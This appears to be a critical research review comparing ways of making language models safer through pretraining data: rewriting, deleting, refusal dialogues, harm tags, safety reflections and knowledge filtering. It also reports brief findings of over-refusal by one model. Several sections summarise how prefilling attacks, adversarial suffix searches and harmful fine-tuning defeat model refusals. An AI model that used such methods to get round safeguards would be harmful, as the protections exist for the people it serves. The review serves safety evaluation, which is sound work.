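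Deleting a few documents could have had a similar effect. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 2% of the samples scored 0.5 for harassment and the rest averaged about 0.02. Deleting that 2%, with no rewriting, would lower the average from 0.0293 to 0.0197, a fall of 33%.

The other measurement was perplexity, calculated with Llama 3 8B:

perplexity = exp(average of −log P(token | the tokens before it))

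A perplexity of 8 means the model is on average as uncertain as if it were choosing between eight equally likely tokens. Rewritten text generally had lower perplexity than the originals, which Liang and colleagues take as evidence of better fluency. Lower perplexity doesn't show whether the text's values changed, because removing stray web code or garbled characters makes text easier to predict whatever opinions it contains.

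### Arabic benchmarks

Liang and colleagues released two main models, LLaMA3-Tamed-8B and LLaMA3-Tamed-70B. They trained each on 100 billion tokens of ordinary text and then on the rewritten Arabic. The table compares them with Meta's original Llama 3 models. ArabicMMLU and EXAMS test school and academic knowledge, ACVA tests familiarity with Arabic culture and values, and AraTrust covers truthfulness, ethics, privacy and safety.

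| Model | ArabicMMLU | EXAMS | ACVA (clean) | ACVA (all) | AraTrust |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 45.8 | 46.3 | 77.5 | 76.7 | 55.0 |
| LLaMA3-Tamed-8B | 50.2 | 46.2 | 80.2 | 78.4 | 55.9 |
| Llama 3 70B | 65.5 | 54.8 | 83.7 | 80.3 | 60.5 |
| LLaMA3-Tamed-70B | 66.6 | 55.5 | 82.6 | 81.4 | 63.4 |

Most scores rose, but the comparison doesn't show that the rewriting caused the gains. The ordinary text included about 38 billion tokens from ArabicText 2022, nearly four times the amount that the small model rewrote, and the original Llama 3 models received none of this extra training. An English-centred model trained on tens of billions of tokens of Arabic should improve on Arabic tests even if none of the text has been rewritten. The 8-billion-parameter model's largest gain was on ArabicMMLU, a knowledge test, while its AraTrust score rose by only one point.

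To isolate the effect of rewriting, Liang and colleagues would have needed to train a third model on the same 100 billion tokens and then on 10 billion tokens of the original Arabic text. Their experiments on harmlessness and helpfulness come closer to this design.

### Harmlessness and helpfulness

These experiments used 700 prompts from BeaverTails, a dataset designed to provoke offensive answers. Liang and colleagues machine-translated the prompts into Arabic, and a native speaker among them checked the translations. Two models answered each prompt, and GPT-4 judged which answer was more harmful and, separately, which was more helpful. GPT-4 tends to favour answers in a certain position, so the researchers varied the order and averaged the results.

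The score is

ω = (wins − losses) ÷ (wins + losses + draws).

If a model won 259 comparisons, lost 241 and drew 200, its score would be (259 − 241) ÷ 700, or 2.6%. The score measures only which of two models did better. Unlike an attack success rate, it doesn't show how often either model complied with a harmful request.

#### Equal amounts of original and rewritten text

The most informative comparison used three copies of Llama 3 8B. One trained on 12 billion tokens of original text, another on 12 billion tokens of rewritten text, and the third on the originals and then the rewrites. All three then went through the same instruction tuning on 50,000 examples so that they could answer questions.

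| Training before instruction tuning | Total tokens | Harmlessness | Helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Originals only | 12B | Baseline | Baseline |
| Rewrites only | 12B | +2.6% | +7.0% |
| Originals, then rewrites | 24B | +2.7% | +7.7% |

The model trained only on rewrites beat the baseline on both measures with the same token budget. This is the study's best evidence for native alignment, but the gain in harmlessness is very small. A 2.6% gain on 700 prompts means about 18 more wins than losses. If 500 of the comparisons had a winner, chance alone would typically produce a gap of about 22 either way. The helpfulness gain, about 49 prompts, is roughly twice what chance would typically produce. Neither calculation allows for differences between training runs, and Liang and colleagues did not report error bars, citing the cost of computing.

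Helpfulness rose almost three times as much as harmlessness, which is what one would expect if the rewrites mainly improved the model's Arabic. If corrected values were the main cause, one would more naturally expect a large gain in harmlessness. Liang and colleagues suggest that Llama 3 was already so well aligned that it had little room to become more harmless. This doesn't fit well with their own benchmarking, which put Llama 3 8B at 51% of GPT-4o's level for harmlessness and 72% for helpfulness, leaving more room to improve on harmlessness.

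The helpfulness score is also hard to interpret on these prompts. They were meant to provoke bad behaviour, and GPT-4 had to ignore safety when it judged helpfulness, so a detailed answer to a harmful request could count as more helpful than a refusal. The test had no set of ordinary, harmless requests, so it could not detect over-refusal.

GPT-4 wrote the example rewrites used to train the small rewriter, and it also judged the answers of the models trained on that rewriter's output. Those models may have picked up some of GPT-4's phrasing, and GPT-4 might have rated their answers higher because of it. Human judges or a different judge model could have tested for this.

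Training on the same number of tokens also doesn't mean training on the same amount of source text. Rewriting reportedly turned 10 billion tokens into 8.6 billion, so 12 billion tokens of rewrites would need about 14 billion tokens of originals. The model trained on rewrites may therefore have covered more material in the same number of tokens, with the junk removed. Or it may have seen some rewrites more than once, since Liang and colleagues report rewriting only 10 billion tokens and don't explain where the rest of the 12 billion came from.

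#### Training on both

Liang and colleagues conclude from the last row that original and rewritten text are "mutually beneficial". But the model trained on both had twice as much training as either of the others, and it beat the model trained on rewrites alone by only 0.1 points on harmlessness (about one prompt) and 0.7 on helpfulness (about five prompts). To tell whether the rewrites or the longer training caused the difference from the baseline, they would have needed a model trained on 24 billion tokens of original text.

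The same problem affects their experiment on the amount of rewritten text. They started with the model trained on 12 billion tokens of original text and added between 4.5 and 12 billion tokens of rewrites. As they added more, helpfulness rose steeply and harmlessness rose slowly. But adding more rewrites also meant more training on Arabic, so the trend might have looked similar if they had added more of the original text instead.

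The study's most prominent safety result is a larger gain. With GPT-4o set at 100%, harmlessness rose from 51.2% for Llama 3 8B to 61.6% for a version trained on originals and rewrites, and helpfulness rose from 72.3% to 77.1%. The improved model was the best one from the ablation and had 24 billion tokens of extra training, which the Llama 3 baseline did not have. Liang and colleagues don't explain how they calculated these percentages. They can't be values of ω, because a model compared with itself would score 0, not 100%. The gain of 10.4 points therefore can't be compared with the gain of 2.6, and only the smaller figure comes from a comparison with equal training.

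### The comparison with preference training

Liang and colleagues compared native alignment with direct preference optimization (DPO), a method that developers already use after pretraining. DPO trains a model on pairs of answers to make it favour the one that people or another model preferred. The researchers instruction-tuned Llama 3 8B and LLaMA3-Tamed-8B in the same way, then trained a copy of each with DPO on an Arabic preference dataset.

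| Model, after instruction tuning | ArabicMMLU | EXAMS | ACVA (clean) | ACVA (all) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 41.7 | 39.8 | 55.6 | 57.1 | 48.5 |
| Llama 3 8B with DPO | 39.8 | 38.6 | 60.1 | 61.5 | 50.0 |
| LLaMA3-Tamed-8B | 41.1 | 41.7 | 66.6 | 67.0 | 54.1 |
| LLaMA3-Tamed-8B with DPO | 39.6 | 39.0 | 68.2 | 66.0 | 53.2 |

Native alignment outperformed DPO, but Liang and colleagues warn that the comparison is not fair, because the two methods used very different amounts of data and work at different stages of training. LLaMA3-Tamed-8B was also trained on the 100 billion tokens of ordinary text, which again included a lot of Arabic. Almost all of its lead over Llama 3 was on the ACVA culture tests. On ArabicMMLU, it led by more than four points before instruction tuning and trailed by half a point afterward, although the two tests also differed in whether the models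 were given worked examples first.

The table has no measure of safety. Preference training often aims to make models refuse harmful requests, which knowledge exams and questions about Arabic culture don't test. Liang and colleagues call the two methods complementary, but adding DPO to LLaMA3-Tamed-8B lowered its average by 0.9 points and raised only one of the four scores. Their data support the weaker claim that a developer can use both.

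### The comparison with data cleaning

An appendix compares native alignment with ordinary data cleaning, this time in English. The cleaned data came from RefinedWeb, an already filtered and deduplicated web corpus. GPT-4 rewrote 4,300 samples from it, and Liang and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen1.5-4B-Chat on these rewrites. The fine-tuned model then rewrote 14,600 other samples. They continued pretraining one copy of a very small model, Qwen1.5-0.5B, on original RefinedWeb text and another on the rewrites, and tested both on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam.

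| Subject group | Before further training | After original text | After rewritten text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanities | 28.0 | 29.3 | 34.0 |
| Science and technology | 12.9 | 25.4 | 27.3 |
| Social science | 14.4 | 29.9 | 32.7 |
| Other | 20.3 | 27.5 | 30.7 |
| Average | 18.32 | 27.71 | 30.73 |

Liang and colleagues conclude that native alignment provides better data than traditional cleaning and works in languages other than Arabic. But the starting model scored 18.32% on MMLU, where random guessing scores about 25% because each question has four options. In science and technology, it scored only about half of what guessing would give. Scores this low more likely mean that the model often failed to answer in a form the scoring software could recognise than that it simply didn't know the answers.

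Other measurements of the same model support this. Qwen, the team that developed it, reports an MMLU score of 39.2%, and Qwen's Hugging Face page for the model lists 39.35% from a public leaderboard. Both tests put five solved questions before each new one, which also show the model how to answer. Liang and colleagues don't specify how many examples they used. All three of their scores, including the one after training on rewrites, are well below the untouched model's score under the usual test conditions.

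The model was also trained on very little text. If each of the 14,600 samples had 1,000 tokens, the total would be about 15 million tokens, roughly a thousandth of the 12 billion in the Arabic ablation. Training on the original web pages still raised the model's exam score by nine points. That is a lot of knowledge to gain from so little text, so training probably changed how the model answered more than what it knew. Rewriting the pages added another three points, perhaps because the tidier text helped the model a little more with the form of its answers.

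MMLU measures capability, so even a reliable gain on it wouldn't show that the model's values had improved. Liang and colleagues themselves attribute the gain to the rewrites' readability and conciseness rather than to corrected values. Maini and colleagues' WRAP had already produced capability gains with prompts that didn't mention values. The appendix therefore compares cleaned text with text that a model has cleaned further, and native alignment, in the sense of corrected values, plays little part in the comparison.

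The study did not repeat its runs. Limited compute is a poor reason for this, because the model was so small and used so little text that running the whole comparison several times would have taken little compute.

### The missing comparisons

None of the experiments included a model trained on value-neutral rewrites. None included a filter that deletes the harmful documents that the rewriter was supposed to fix. In the side experiment on example rewrites, Liang and colleagues did train rewriters on three different random samples to allow for chance. But they report no repeated runs for the models trained on the rewritten text, so it is unclear how much those models' scores vary by chance. The experiments differ in whether the models being compared had equal training:

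| Experiment | Model with rewrites | Comparison model | Equal training? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arabic benchmarks | 100B original tokens, then 10B rewritten | Llama 3 with no further training | No |
| Rewrites in place of originals | 12B rewritten tokens | 12B original tokens | Yes |
| Rewrites after originals | 12B original tokens, then 12B rewritten | 12B original tokens | No |
| Increasing amounts of rewrites | 12B original tokens, then 4.5B to 12B rewritten | 12B original tokens | No |
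| Preference training | 110B tokens, then instruction tuning | Instruction tuning, then DPO | No |
| Data cleaning | 14,600 rewritten samples | Original RefinedWeb text | Probably close |

Only the comparison that replaced 12 billion original tokens with 12 billion rewritten ones both kept the amount of training equal and tested behaviour. It shows that the rewritten text, which was deduplicated, cleaned, corrected and partly filtered, may be somewhat better than the originals, but not which of those changes helped.

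#### Is scarce text too valuable to delete?

Liang and colleagues argue for rewriting Arabic data instead of filtering it. Arabic has much less text than English, so they consider it essential to keep and use what exists, even if some of it is unaligned. They concede that in a language with plenty of text, such as English, discarding bad documents is often more practical because rewriting is expensive. Experiments on capability somewhat support their argument, since rewriting has been most useful when developers would otherwise run short of good text.

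However, the moderation scores suggest that a filter would have removed little. The average scores for the four kinds of harm in the original samples add up to about 0.051, so at most about 10% of the samples could have scored above 0.5 for any of the four. The real share was probably much smaller, because lower scores also contribute to the average. Rewriting reduced the number of tokens by 14%, although much of that loss was presumably advertisements and web code. A stricter filter would remove more, and a moderation classifier might miss some offensive Arabic. Still, a model trained on the same corpus without the flagged documents would have shown whether removing them mattered.

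#### Cost and prevention

Liang and colleagues also argue that preventing a problem often takes fewer resources than correcting it later, so native alignment should be more efficient than post-training alone. They don't report how much compute a post-training method would need to achieve the same safety. They report that generating the 10 billion tokens took 48 hours, while pretraining the 8-billion-parameter model took one day. If all 2,048 of their GPUs worked on the rewriting, it used about 98,000 GPU-hours and produced about 100,000 tokens per GPU-hour. REWIRE produced about ten times as many tokens per GPU-hour with a 70-billion-parameter rewriter. The chat models still needed instruction tuning afterwards.

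The prevention argument also depends on a model trained only on harmless text learning only harmless behaviour. But *Beyond Safe Data* (2026) reports that models trained only on safe medical text may still become able to respond to harmful queries.

Liang and colleagues say they didn't compare native alignment with existing alignment methods because no suitable and fair benchmark exists, and because the approaches don't compete, since one model can use both. That is a reasonable answer for post-training, but it doesn't apply to filtering or value-neutral rewriting. Both change the pretraining data at the same stage as native alignment, and the study could have compared all three directly on the BeaverTails test.

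Other researchers could fill some of these gaps using the public release, FreedomIntelligence's *AceGPT-v2* (2024), which includes GPT-4's example rewrites, the rewritten Arabic text and the trained models. The release comes with a warning that the models have not been exhaustively checked for safety. Sorting a sample of GPT-4's edits into corrected attitudes, deleted content and plain cleaning would give a first estimate of how much the small model had learned to rewrite values.

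## Does rewriting harmful text make models safer than deleting it?

In the main experiment comparing rewriting with deletion, a model trained on rewritten harmful text complied with fewer harmful requests than a model trained with that text deleted. But much of the overall improvement came from new teaching material rather than from corrected web pages. Deletion has done better at keeping dangerous technical knowledge out of a model, and developers still use it. Reflection AI, for example, filtered harmful content out of Beam's pretraining data and then trained the model further for safety.

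### How Safety Pretraining treats harmful text

In 2025, a team that included WRAP's lead researcher developed Safety Pretraining, which combines deletion, rewriting and newly written lessons. The team trained the resulting 1.7-billion-parameter models, called SafeLM, on FineWeb-Edu, programming questions, mathematics and Cosmopedia.

A language model and a smaller classifier together scored each document from 0 (safest) to 5 (least safe). The score determined what happened to the document.

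| Score | Typical content | Treatment |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing unsafe | Kept unchanged |
| 1 | Mild profanity or mild adult themes | Rewritten |
| 2 | Minor personal insults, amateur medical or financial advice | Rewritten |
| 3 | Stereotypes or insults about social groups, moderate violence | Rewritten |
| 4 | Slurs, extremist beliefs, detailed references to crime | Turned into refusal dialogues |
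| 5 | Hate speech, violent threats, instructions for illegal or harmful acts | Turned into refusal dialogues |

SafeLM's developers wanted to catch as much unsafe text as possible, so they accepted a scoring system that also flagged some harmless pages. The models they rejected were sometimes much worse. One gave a page of Christmas worksheets for young children a score of 3 for "illegal activity".

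The forum post about copper pipe would probably score 3 because of its remark about immigrants. An 8-billion-parameter Llama model would then rewrite it for middle-school pupils in a randomly chosen style, such as a podcast, a textbook chapter or a teacher's script. The prompts require the model to keep the original ideas, explain why any sensitive idea is sensitive, and make every sentence safe even out of context. Rewrites from earlier prompts for a summary or a short disclaimer had lost important details.

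One of the styles is a conversation between a parent and a child. For the forum post, the child might ask why the steel pipe rusted, and the parent would explain what a dielectric union does. The child might then mention that the poster calls immigrants lazy. The parent would answer that one plumber's mistake is no evidence about millions of other people, and that repeating such remarks can lead others to treat them unfairly. The parent would end by encouraging the child to keep asking questions. Like the earlier rewrite that answered the insult, this one changes the post's language and form as well as its attitude.

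For the worst documents, a model wrote dialogues in which a user asks for something harmful related to the document and an assistant politely refuses, explains the problem and, where appropriate, suggests an alternative. Another prompt turned such dialogues into moral-education texts that read like articles on an ethics blog or a website about good behaviour online.

In the last treatment, the developers inserted a special marker, called a harm tag, at random points in unsafe text, at a rate of 5% of the text's length. When the finished model writes an answer, a search procedure keeps several possible continuations and, at each step, discards the half most likely to be followed by the tag.

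### What each treatment added

The developers then instruction-tuned all the models on data that included examples of refusing harmful requests. Afterwards the models refused almost every direct harmful request, which left little difference to measure. The developers therefore fine-tuned each model on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, because harmless training of this kind often weakens refusals. They then measured the attack success rate, the share of harmful requests the model complied with.

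| Pretraining data | Attack success rate | Change from the row above |
|---|---|---|
| Raw data | 38.8% | |
| Only documents that scored 0 | 43.8% | +5.0 points |
| The same, plus rewrites of documents that scored 1 to 3 | 33.6% | −10.2 points |
| The same, plus refusal dialogues | 25.1% | −8.5 points |
| The same, plus moral education | 20.0% | −5.1 points |

Adding the rewrites lowered the attack success rate by 10.2 points (23% in relative terms) compared with deletion, but by only 5.2 points (13%) compared with raw data. Even the smaller reduction isn't due to rewriting alone, because the raw data still contained the documents that scored 4 or 5, and the model with rewrites wasn't trained on them.

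The deletion was also unusually strict. It removed everything that scored 1 or more, which could include a page with one mild swearword or a brief mention of a controversial topic. A developer would more plausibly delete only the worst pages, but the ablation includes no model trained that way. Rewriting beat deleting nearly everything questionable by 10.2 points, and its advantage over a moderate filter could be smaller.

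From raw data to the last row, the attack success rate fell by 18.8 points. Refusals and moral education account for 13.6 of those points, nearly three-quarters. These texts take a topic from a web page and teach the model something the page never contained, rather than correcting the page's content. The refusal dialogues also closely resemble the test, in which a user makes a harmful request and the model either complies or refuses. Some of the gain may therefore come from practice with the test's format, as with question-answer rewrites and reading tests, rather than from making the web's existing text less harmful.

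The first rewrites contain new lessons too, because the prompts asked for explanations of why ideas are harmful. The ablation lacks a value-neutral rewrite of the same documents, so it can't separate the effect of those explanations from the effect of simpler language or a new format. It also lacks a model trained on raw data plus refusals and moral education, which would show whether the rewriting was needed.

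Moral education brought the smallest of the three improvements in SafeLM's attack success rate, although the developers describe it as bringing the largest gain. The model with moral education had the lowest rate of the five, but the developers added this step last, when there was the least left to improve. The figures therefore don't show how well moral education would work alone.

Adding harm tags and the search procedure lowered the attack success rate to about 8%. The rate was about 30% when the developers used the tags only during instruction tuning, so including them in pretraining seems to have helped. Before any instruction tuning, the model trained with the full method had an attack success rate of 11% on harmful requests reworded as text to continue, compared with 44% for a model with ordinary pretraining. *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* (2026)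 later varied how early in pretraining such data appears.

#### Effects on capability and helpfulness

None of these treatments changed capability much. Average accuracy on nine standard tests was 42.8% with raw data, 42.7% after deletion, 43.5% with rewrites and 42.9% with all the data treatments except harm tags. SafeLM's developers warn that training only on safe documents risks losing factual knowledge, but the scores showed little such loss. On TriviaQA, a test of factual recall, accuracy fell from 35.2% to 34.6% after deletion and to 33.0% when the training data included the rewrites.

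SafeLM's developers also tested it on 300 harmless requests that sound harmful and found no increase in refusals, but *Beyond Safe Data* later found that it refused many ordinary requests.

### Why harmful examples might help

SafeLM's developers think deletion backfired because a model that has never seen unsafe text can't learn how to respond to it. Older results fit this explanation. *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data* (2023) found that toxicity filtering made models less likely to produce toxic text but worse at recognising it, much as Welbl and colleagues had found.

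Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, tested the idea by adding harmful text instead of removing it. They trained one-billion-parameter models on C4 mixed with posts from 4chan, an anonymous forum known for abusive discussions. They kept the amount of C4 fixed and varied the share of 4chan text from 0 to 25%, training two models on each mix. The largest mix had 25.7 billion tokens.

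They then tried several ways of making the models less toxic. One was steering, which finds a direction in a model's internal activations that separates toxic from harmless text, then pushes the activations away from the toxic side as the model writes. The table shows how toxic Perspective rated the models' answers, from 0 to 100, on prompts from ToxiGen, a dataset about 13 demographic groups.

| Method applied after pretraining | No 4chan text | 10% 4chan text |
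|---|---|---|
| None | 41.4 | 49.5 |
| A prompt asking for respectful answers | 32.1 | 29.1 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 39.3 | 37.6 |
| Direct preference optimization | 38.9 | 27.5 |
| Weak steering | 36.3 | 16.3 |
| Strong steering | 19.8 | 2.6 |

The model trained with 4chan data was more toxic to begin with, but every detoxification method left it less toxic than the model trained only on C4. The benefit of steering peaked at about 10% 4chan data and then shrank.

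Li and colleagues explain this by how a model stores concepts. A model has to represent more features than it has internal dimensions, so their directions overlap. They measure the overlap for feature *i* as

entanglement of *i* = the largest value of |vᵢ · vⱼ| for any other feature *j*,

where each v is a direction of length 1. A value of 0 means that the feature is at right angles to all the others, and a value of 1 means that it shares a direction with one of them. In tiny models that had to store 12 patterns in four dimensions, a pattern that was rare in the training data overlapped more with the others. More examples of it reduced the overlap. If toxicity works the same way, a model that has seen plenty of it can suppress it with less damage to everything else.

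The larger models provide weaker evidence for the same conclusion. Simple classifiers using the models' activations were about one percentage point more accurate on average at detecting toxic text when 4chan text made up 25% of the models' training data.

However, strong steering raised the loss on ordinary web text from 2.62 to 3.23 in the 4chan model and from 2.60 to 2.88 in the clean one. Weak steering gives a fairer comparison because it left the two models with almost equal losses (2.65 and 2.63). The 4chan model was still much less toxic than the clean one.

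The results on harmful requests are less clear. Li and colleagues attacked the models with automatically generated text designed to make them comply. With strong steering, the attack worked on 38.5% of 200 prompts for the 4chan model and 46% for the clean one, a difference of 15 prompts that could be due to chance. Without steering, the rates were 82% and 80%.

This is an argument against deleting harmful text, but not necessarily for rewriting it, since the 4chan posts helped in their original wording. In the Safety Pretraining ablation, training on raw data also produced a safer model than training on filtered data. Rewriting is therefore justified only if it works better than leaving the text unchanged, and the evidence that it does is the 5.2-point gain.

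### Can a model learn to do harm from safe text?

Deletion and rewriting both aim to make the training text safe. *Beyond Safe Data* argues that even an entirely safe corpus would not be enough to make a model safe, because the model can combine harmless facts into harmful answers. *No Safe Dose* (2026) reports that image generators still produced unsafe images when their training data contained no unsafe images.

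#### An invented medical world

*Beyond Safe Data* invented 10,000 drugs and 1,500 health effects, and set which drugs cause which effects, to control exactly what a model learned. It then generated about 2.5 billion tokens of text about these links and trained models with 135 million parameters on different versions of the text.

The text might say that a certain drug leads to heart failure, which a patient needs to know. Or it might start from heart failure and name a drug that causes it, which could help a poisoner. The researchers treated only the second kind as harmful. After pretraining, they taught every model to refuse requests for drugs that cause harmful effects.

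The researchers tested the models with a prefilling attack, in which the attacker writes the first word or so of the answer and the model has to continue it. In a separate test, they fine-tuned the models on harmless questions and then asked the harmful ones.

| Treatment of the pretraining text | Success of prefilling attacks | Success after harmless fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Delete text that names a drug for a harmful effect | 30.6% | 43.2% |
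| Rewrite that text | 43.0% | 62.0% |
| Delete all text about harmful effects | Near 0% | Near 0% |
| Delete text that names a drug for a harmful effect, and insert safety reflections | 7.6% | 2.2% |

The narrower deletion failed because it left in text stating that a drug leads to heart failure. From texts about harmless effects, the model learned to answer questions in reverse, so it could still name the drug when asked what causes heart failure.

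Rewriting did worse than deletion here, whereas Safety Pretraining found the opposite. The rewrites described the harmful effect as dangerous but presumably still named the drug, so the model could learn the link between the drug and the effect along with the warning.

Deleting all text about harmful effects stopped the attacks but lowered accuracy on legitimate questions from 73.5% to 53.9%. Some of that loss was unavoidable because the legitimate questions included ones about harmful side effects, and the researchers had deleted those facts. The model with safety reflections scored 75.0%.

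#### Inserting reflections

*Beyond Safe Data* proposes Safety Reflection Pretraining, which inserts short safety labels, called safety reflections, into the training text. The method divides each document into segments of up to about 100 words. A small classifier labels each segment safe or unsafe and, for unsafe segments, names the type of harm. The label goes after the segment, and the original wording stays unchanged. An end-of-text marker accompanies each unsafe label so that the model learns to stop generating text there. The instruction-tuning data get the same labels.

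The researchers tested this on real text with 1.7-billion-parameter models trained on 100 billion tokens of FineWeb-Edu. They used both prefilling and an automated search for strings that make a model comply, with harmful requests from two sets, DirectHarm4 and AdvBench. The table gives the share of answers that a judge model rated as complying.

| Model | Prefilling | Search attack, DirectHarm4 | Search attack, AdvBench |
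|---|---|---|---|
| No reflections | 64.2% | 21.2% | 35.7% |
| SafeLM | 60.9% | 24.9% | 23.6% |
| Reflections in pretraining only | 65.5% | 22.4% | 60.2% |
| Reflections in post-training only | 17.7% | 4.9% | 7.4% |
| Reflections in both | 7.5% | 2.9% | 1.6% |

SafeLM did little better than the ordinary model against prefilling. This is weak evidence against rewriting, though, because SafeLM had different post-training and about six times as much pretraining text.

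Reflections in pretraining helped against prefilling attacks, but only when post-training included them too. In pretraining alone they didn't help, probably because ordinary post-training taught the model to answer without them, and on AdvBench the attack succeeded more often. Reflections in post-training alone provided about four-fifths of the improvement from using them in both stages. Adding them to pretraining as well cut the remaining attack success rate by more than half.

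The method also depends on who controls the model. If the provider can't add its own safety examples to later fine-tuning or change how the model starts its answers, fine-tuning on harmful examples raises the attack success rate from 7.0% to 79.5%.

### Deleting dangerous knowledge

The case for deletion is strongest for facts that a model should not know at all. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tried to keep weapons-relevant biology out of models whose weights anyone can download. Users can retrain such models, and ordinary safety training usually fails within a few hundred steps of adversarial fine-tuning, so learned refusals offer little protection.

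The models had 6.9 billion parameters and were trained on 550 billion tokens. A filter removed every document with at least two terms from a list drawn from papers on the topic, which was about 8.4% of pretraining documents. For the last 50 billion tokens, one version used a classifier to restore the removed documents that were harmless. Even with the classifier, filtering took less than 1% of the training compute.

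O'Brien and colleagues measured knowledge with multiple-choice questions on biology that is related to bioweapons but relatively harmless. Many of the original questions were easy to guess, and always choosing the longest answer gave 46% accuracy, so they dropped questions that other models could answer from the answer options alone.

| Test | Unfiltered model | Filtered model |
|---|---|---|
| Weapons-related biology | 43.6% | 33.9% |
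| MMLU | 45.7% | 44.7% |
| HellaSwag | 55.2% | 55.8% |
| LAMBADA | 51.9% | 54.1% |

Guessing would score 25% on the biology questions, so deletion removed about half of the model's advantage over chance. It barely changed the model's general ability. In a harder version of the questions, where the model had to score each answer without seeing the others, the filtered models did no better than chance.

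The filtered models also resisted 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on 305 million tokens of the kind of text that the filter had removed. By contrast, circuit breaking, a post-training defence that scrambles a model's internal activity on harmful topics, quickly stopped working after fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia text. An attacker could train for longer at little extra cost, but O'Brien and colleagues expect good training data to be harder to get than compute.

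Deletion didn't make the models refuse to help, and the filtered models answered well when a question came with a scientific abstract that contained the answer. A model that can search the web could therefore recover much of what its developers had deleted. Circuit breaking protected against supplied text, so it complements deletion. But neither method, nor the two together, withstood an attack that used both fine-tuning and supplied text.

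#### Rewriting facts instead of deleting them

O'Brien and colleagues also had Claude 3.7 Sonnet rewrite the dangerous papers with false information, hoping that wrong beliefs would protect a model better than ignorance. One version changed technical details in ways a non-expert wouldn't notice, and the other replaced much of the content with school-level cell biology. They mixed these documents into the last part of training.

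The false documents made the models slightly slower to learn the real facts on one type of test, but overall they were not clearly better than deletion, and they often raised scores on the dangerous topic. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that the documents familiarised the models with biological language, which made the correct options easier to guess. They also wrote each document separately, so the false claims may not have formed a coherent belief.

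Safety Pretraining's rewrites instead keep the facts and add a warning. Neither approach suits dangerous technical knowledge well, because a faithful rewrite leaves the knowledge in the corpus, and a deliberately false one takes much more work than deletion for no clear gain.

### Willingness and knowledge

Deletion can appear more or less effective depending partly on how a study defines failure. Li and colleagues measured whether a model writes abusive text, which takes no special knowledge. In the Safety Pretraining ablation, the judge decided whether a response was a clear example of the harmful behaviour, without checking whether any instructions in it would work. A model can fail either test by being too willing to comply. In *Deep Ignorance*, a model failed by answering a technical question correctly, and its willingness to help did not affect the score.

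O'Brien and colleagues propose that this difference explains the conflicting results. A tendency such as rudeness or compliance can emerge from many kinds of text, so deleting the worst examples doesn't prevent it and may leave the model less able to recognise harm. A precise scientific fact appears in relatively few documents, so a model trained without them will know little about it. *Alignment Pretraining* is consistent with this. It notes that filtering can leave models ignorant of technical topics, but reports that models behave better when trained on text about AI systems that make good decisions than when trained without such text.

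To test their explanation, O'Brien and colleagues attacked two of the Safety Pretraining models, one trained on raw data and one on filtered data. The filtered model was only slightly more resistant to hostile fine-tuning, and it was much more vulnerable to prompts containing examples of an assistant complying with harmful requests. Filtering therefore did little to make the model less willing to comply with such requests, as they had predicted. However, these models were much smaller than the ones in their biology experiments.

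In the invented medical world, an attack succeeded only if the model answered and named the right drug, so the test measured both willingness to answer and knowledge. This may be why rewriting did so badly there. The experiment also shows a limit of deletion, since a model can work out a missing fact from related ones. The filter in *Deep Ignorance* avoided much of this problem by removing nearly everything on the topic, including many harmless documents. That is practical for a narrow subject like weapons-related biology, but less so for prejudice and insults, which occur in text about almost everything.

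Deleting the forum post would lose its plumbing advice without making a model much less inclined to insult immigrants. But if a paper is about making a virus more transmissible, a rewrite with warnings would keep the information that the developer doesn't want the model to learn. O'Brien and colleagues did not attack the SafeLM version trained on rewrites, so their experiment doesn't show whether training on rewrites would have protected against the same prompts better than deletion did.

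## How can the effect of corrected values be isolated?

To measure the effect of corrected values alone, researchers need versions of the same corpus that differ only in values or only in form. Neither the native alignment study nor the Safety Pretraining ablation had such versions. The closest experiment so far used fine-tuning, which takes far less compute than pretraining.

### Five versions of one corpus

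The test starts with a web corpus in which a classifier has flagged the harmful or biased documents. Researchers then make five versions that differ only in those documents and train a model on each.

| Version | What happens to a flagged document | The forum post about copper pipe |
|---|---|---|
| Original (O) | Nothing | The errors, advertisement and insult all stay |
| Deletion with refill (D) | An unflagged document of similar length replaces it | The plumbing advice goes too |
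| Value-neutral rewrite (N) | A rewriter improves the form and keeps the attitudes | Clean prose that still calls immigrants lazy |
| Value rewrite (V) | The same rewriter improves the form and corrects the attitudes | Clean prose without the insult |
| Style-preserving value edit (E) | The same rewriter changes only the offending words | The misspelled post, advertisement included, now ending "didnt know that, so ask before you hire" |

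If the deleted documents were not replaced, the deletion model would train on less text or repeat the remaining text more often. The replacements should resemble the deleted documents in topic and source. If encyclopedia entries replaced forum posts, the comparison would mix the effect of deletion with the effect of better text.

The neutral rewrite is hard to produce because a rewriter trained to be polite may soften insults even when instructed to keep them. The neutral version would then contain some corrected values, and the comparison would understate their effect. Researchers can check for this by scoring the originals and the neutral rewrites for harm. The two average scores should be similar.

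If the value rewrite adds a rebuttal, the neutral rewrite needs to add an equally long passage unrelated to values, such as an explanation of galvanic corrosion. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues, 2026) inserted short comments on values into web documents and used summaries instead in one of its controls.

For the style-preserving edit, Shao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Detoxification for LLM*, developed a method that comes close. A language model rewrites a toxic text under an instruction to keep its meaning. As it writes, the system lowers the probability of words that a second model, fine-tuned on hate speech, rates as much more likely than the first model does. It produces several versions and keeps the one with the highest score:

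score = λ × (1 − toxicity) + (1 − λ) × similarity in meaning to the original

λ sets the balance between the two aims. After fine-tuning on the rewritten text, GPT-2 XL's chance of writing at least one toxic continuation in 25 tries was 18%, compared with 42% before detoxification. However, the same toxicity classifier helped to choose the rewrites and also scored the models. The formula also rewards similar meaning, not similar style, so a fluent paraphrase of a clumsy post could still win.

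### Effects as differences between models

Let each letter stand for the average result of models trained on that version, such as their attack success rate. Then:

- Total effect of value rewriting = V − O
- Effect of better form = N − O
- Effect of corrected values in improved text = V − N
- Effect of corrected values in the original style = E − O
- Value rewriting compared with deletion = V − D

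The total effect divides exactly into form and values: V − O = (N − O) + (V − N).

Four of the versions make a two-by-two design, with original or improved form and unchanged or corrected values. The attack success rates below are invented.

| | Values unchanged | Values corrected |
|---|---|---|
| Original form | O = 40% | E = 38% |
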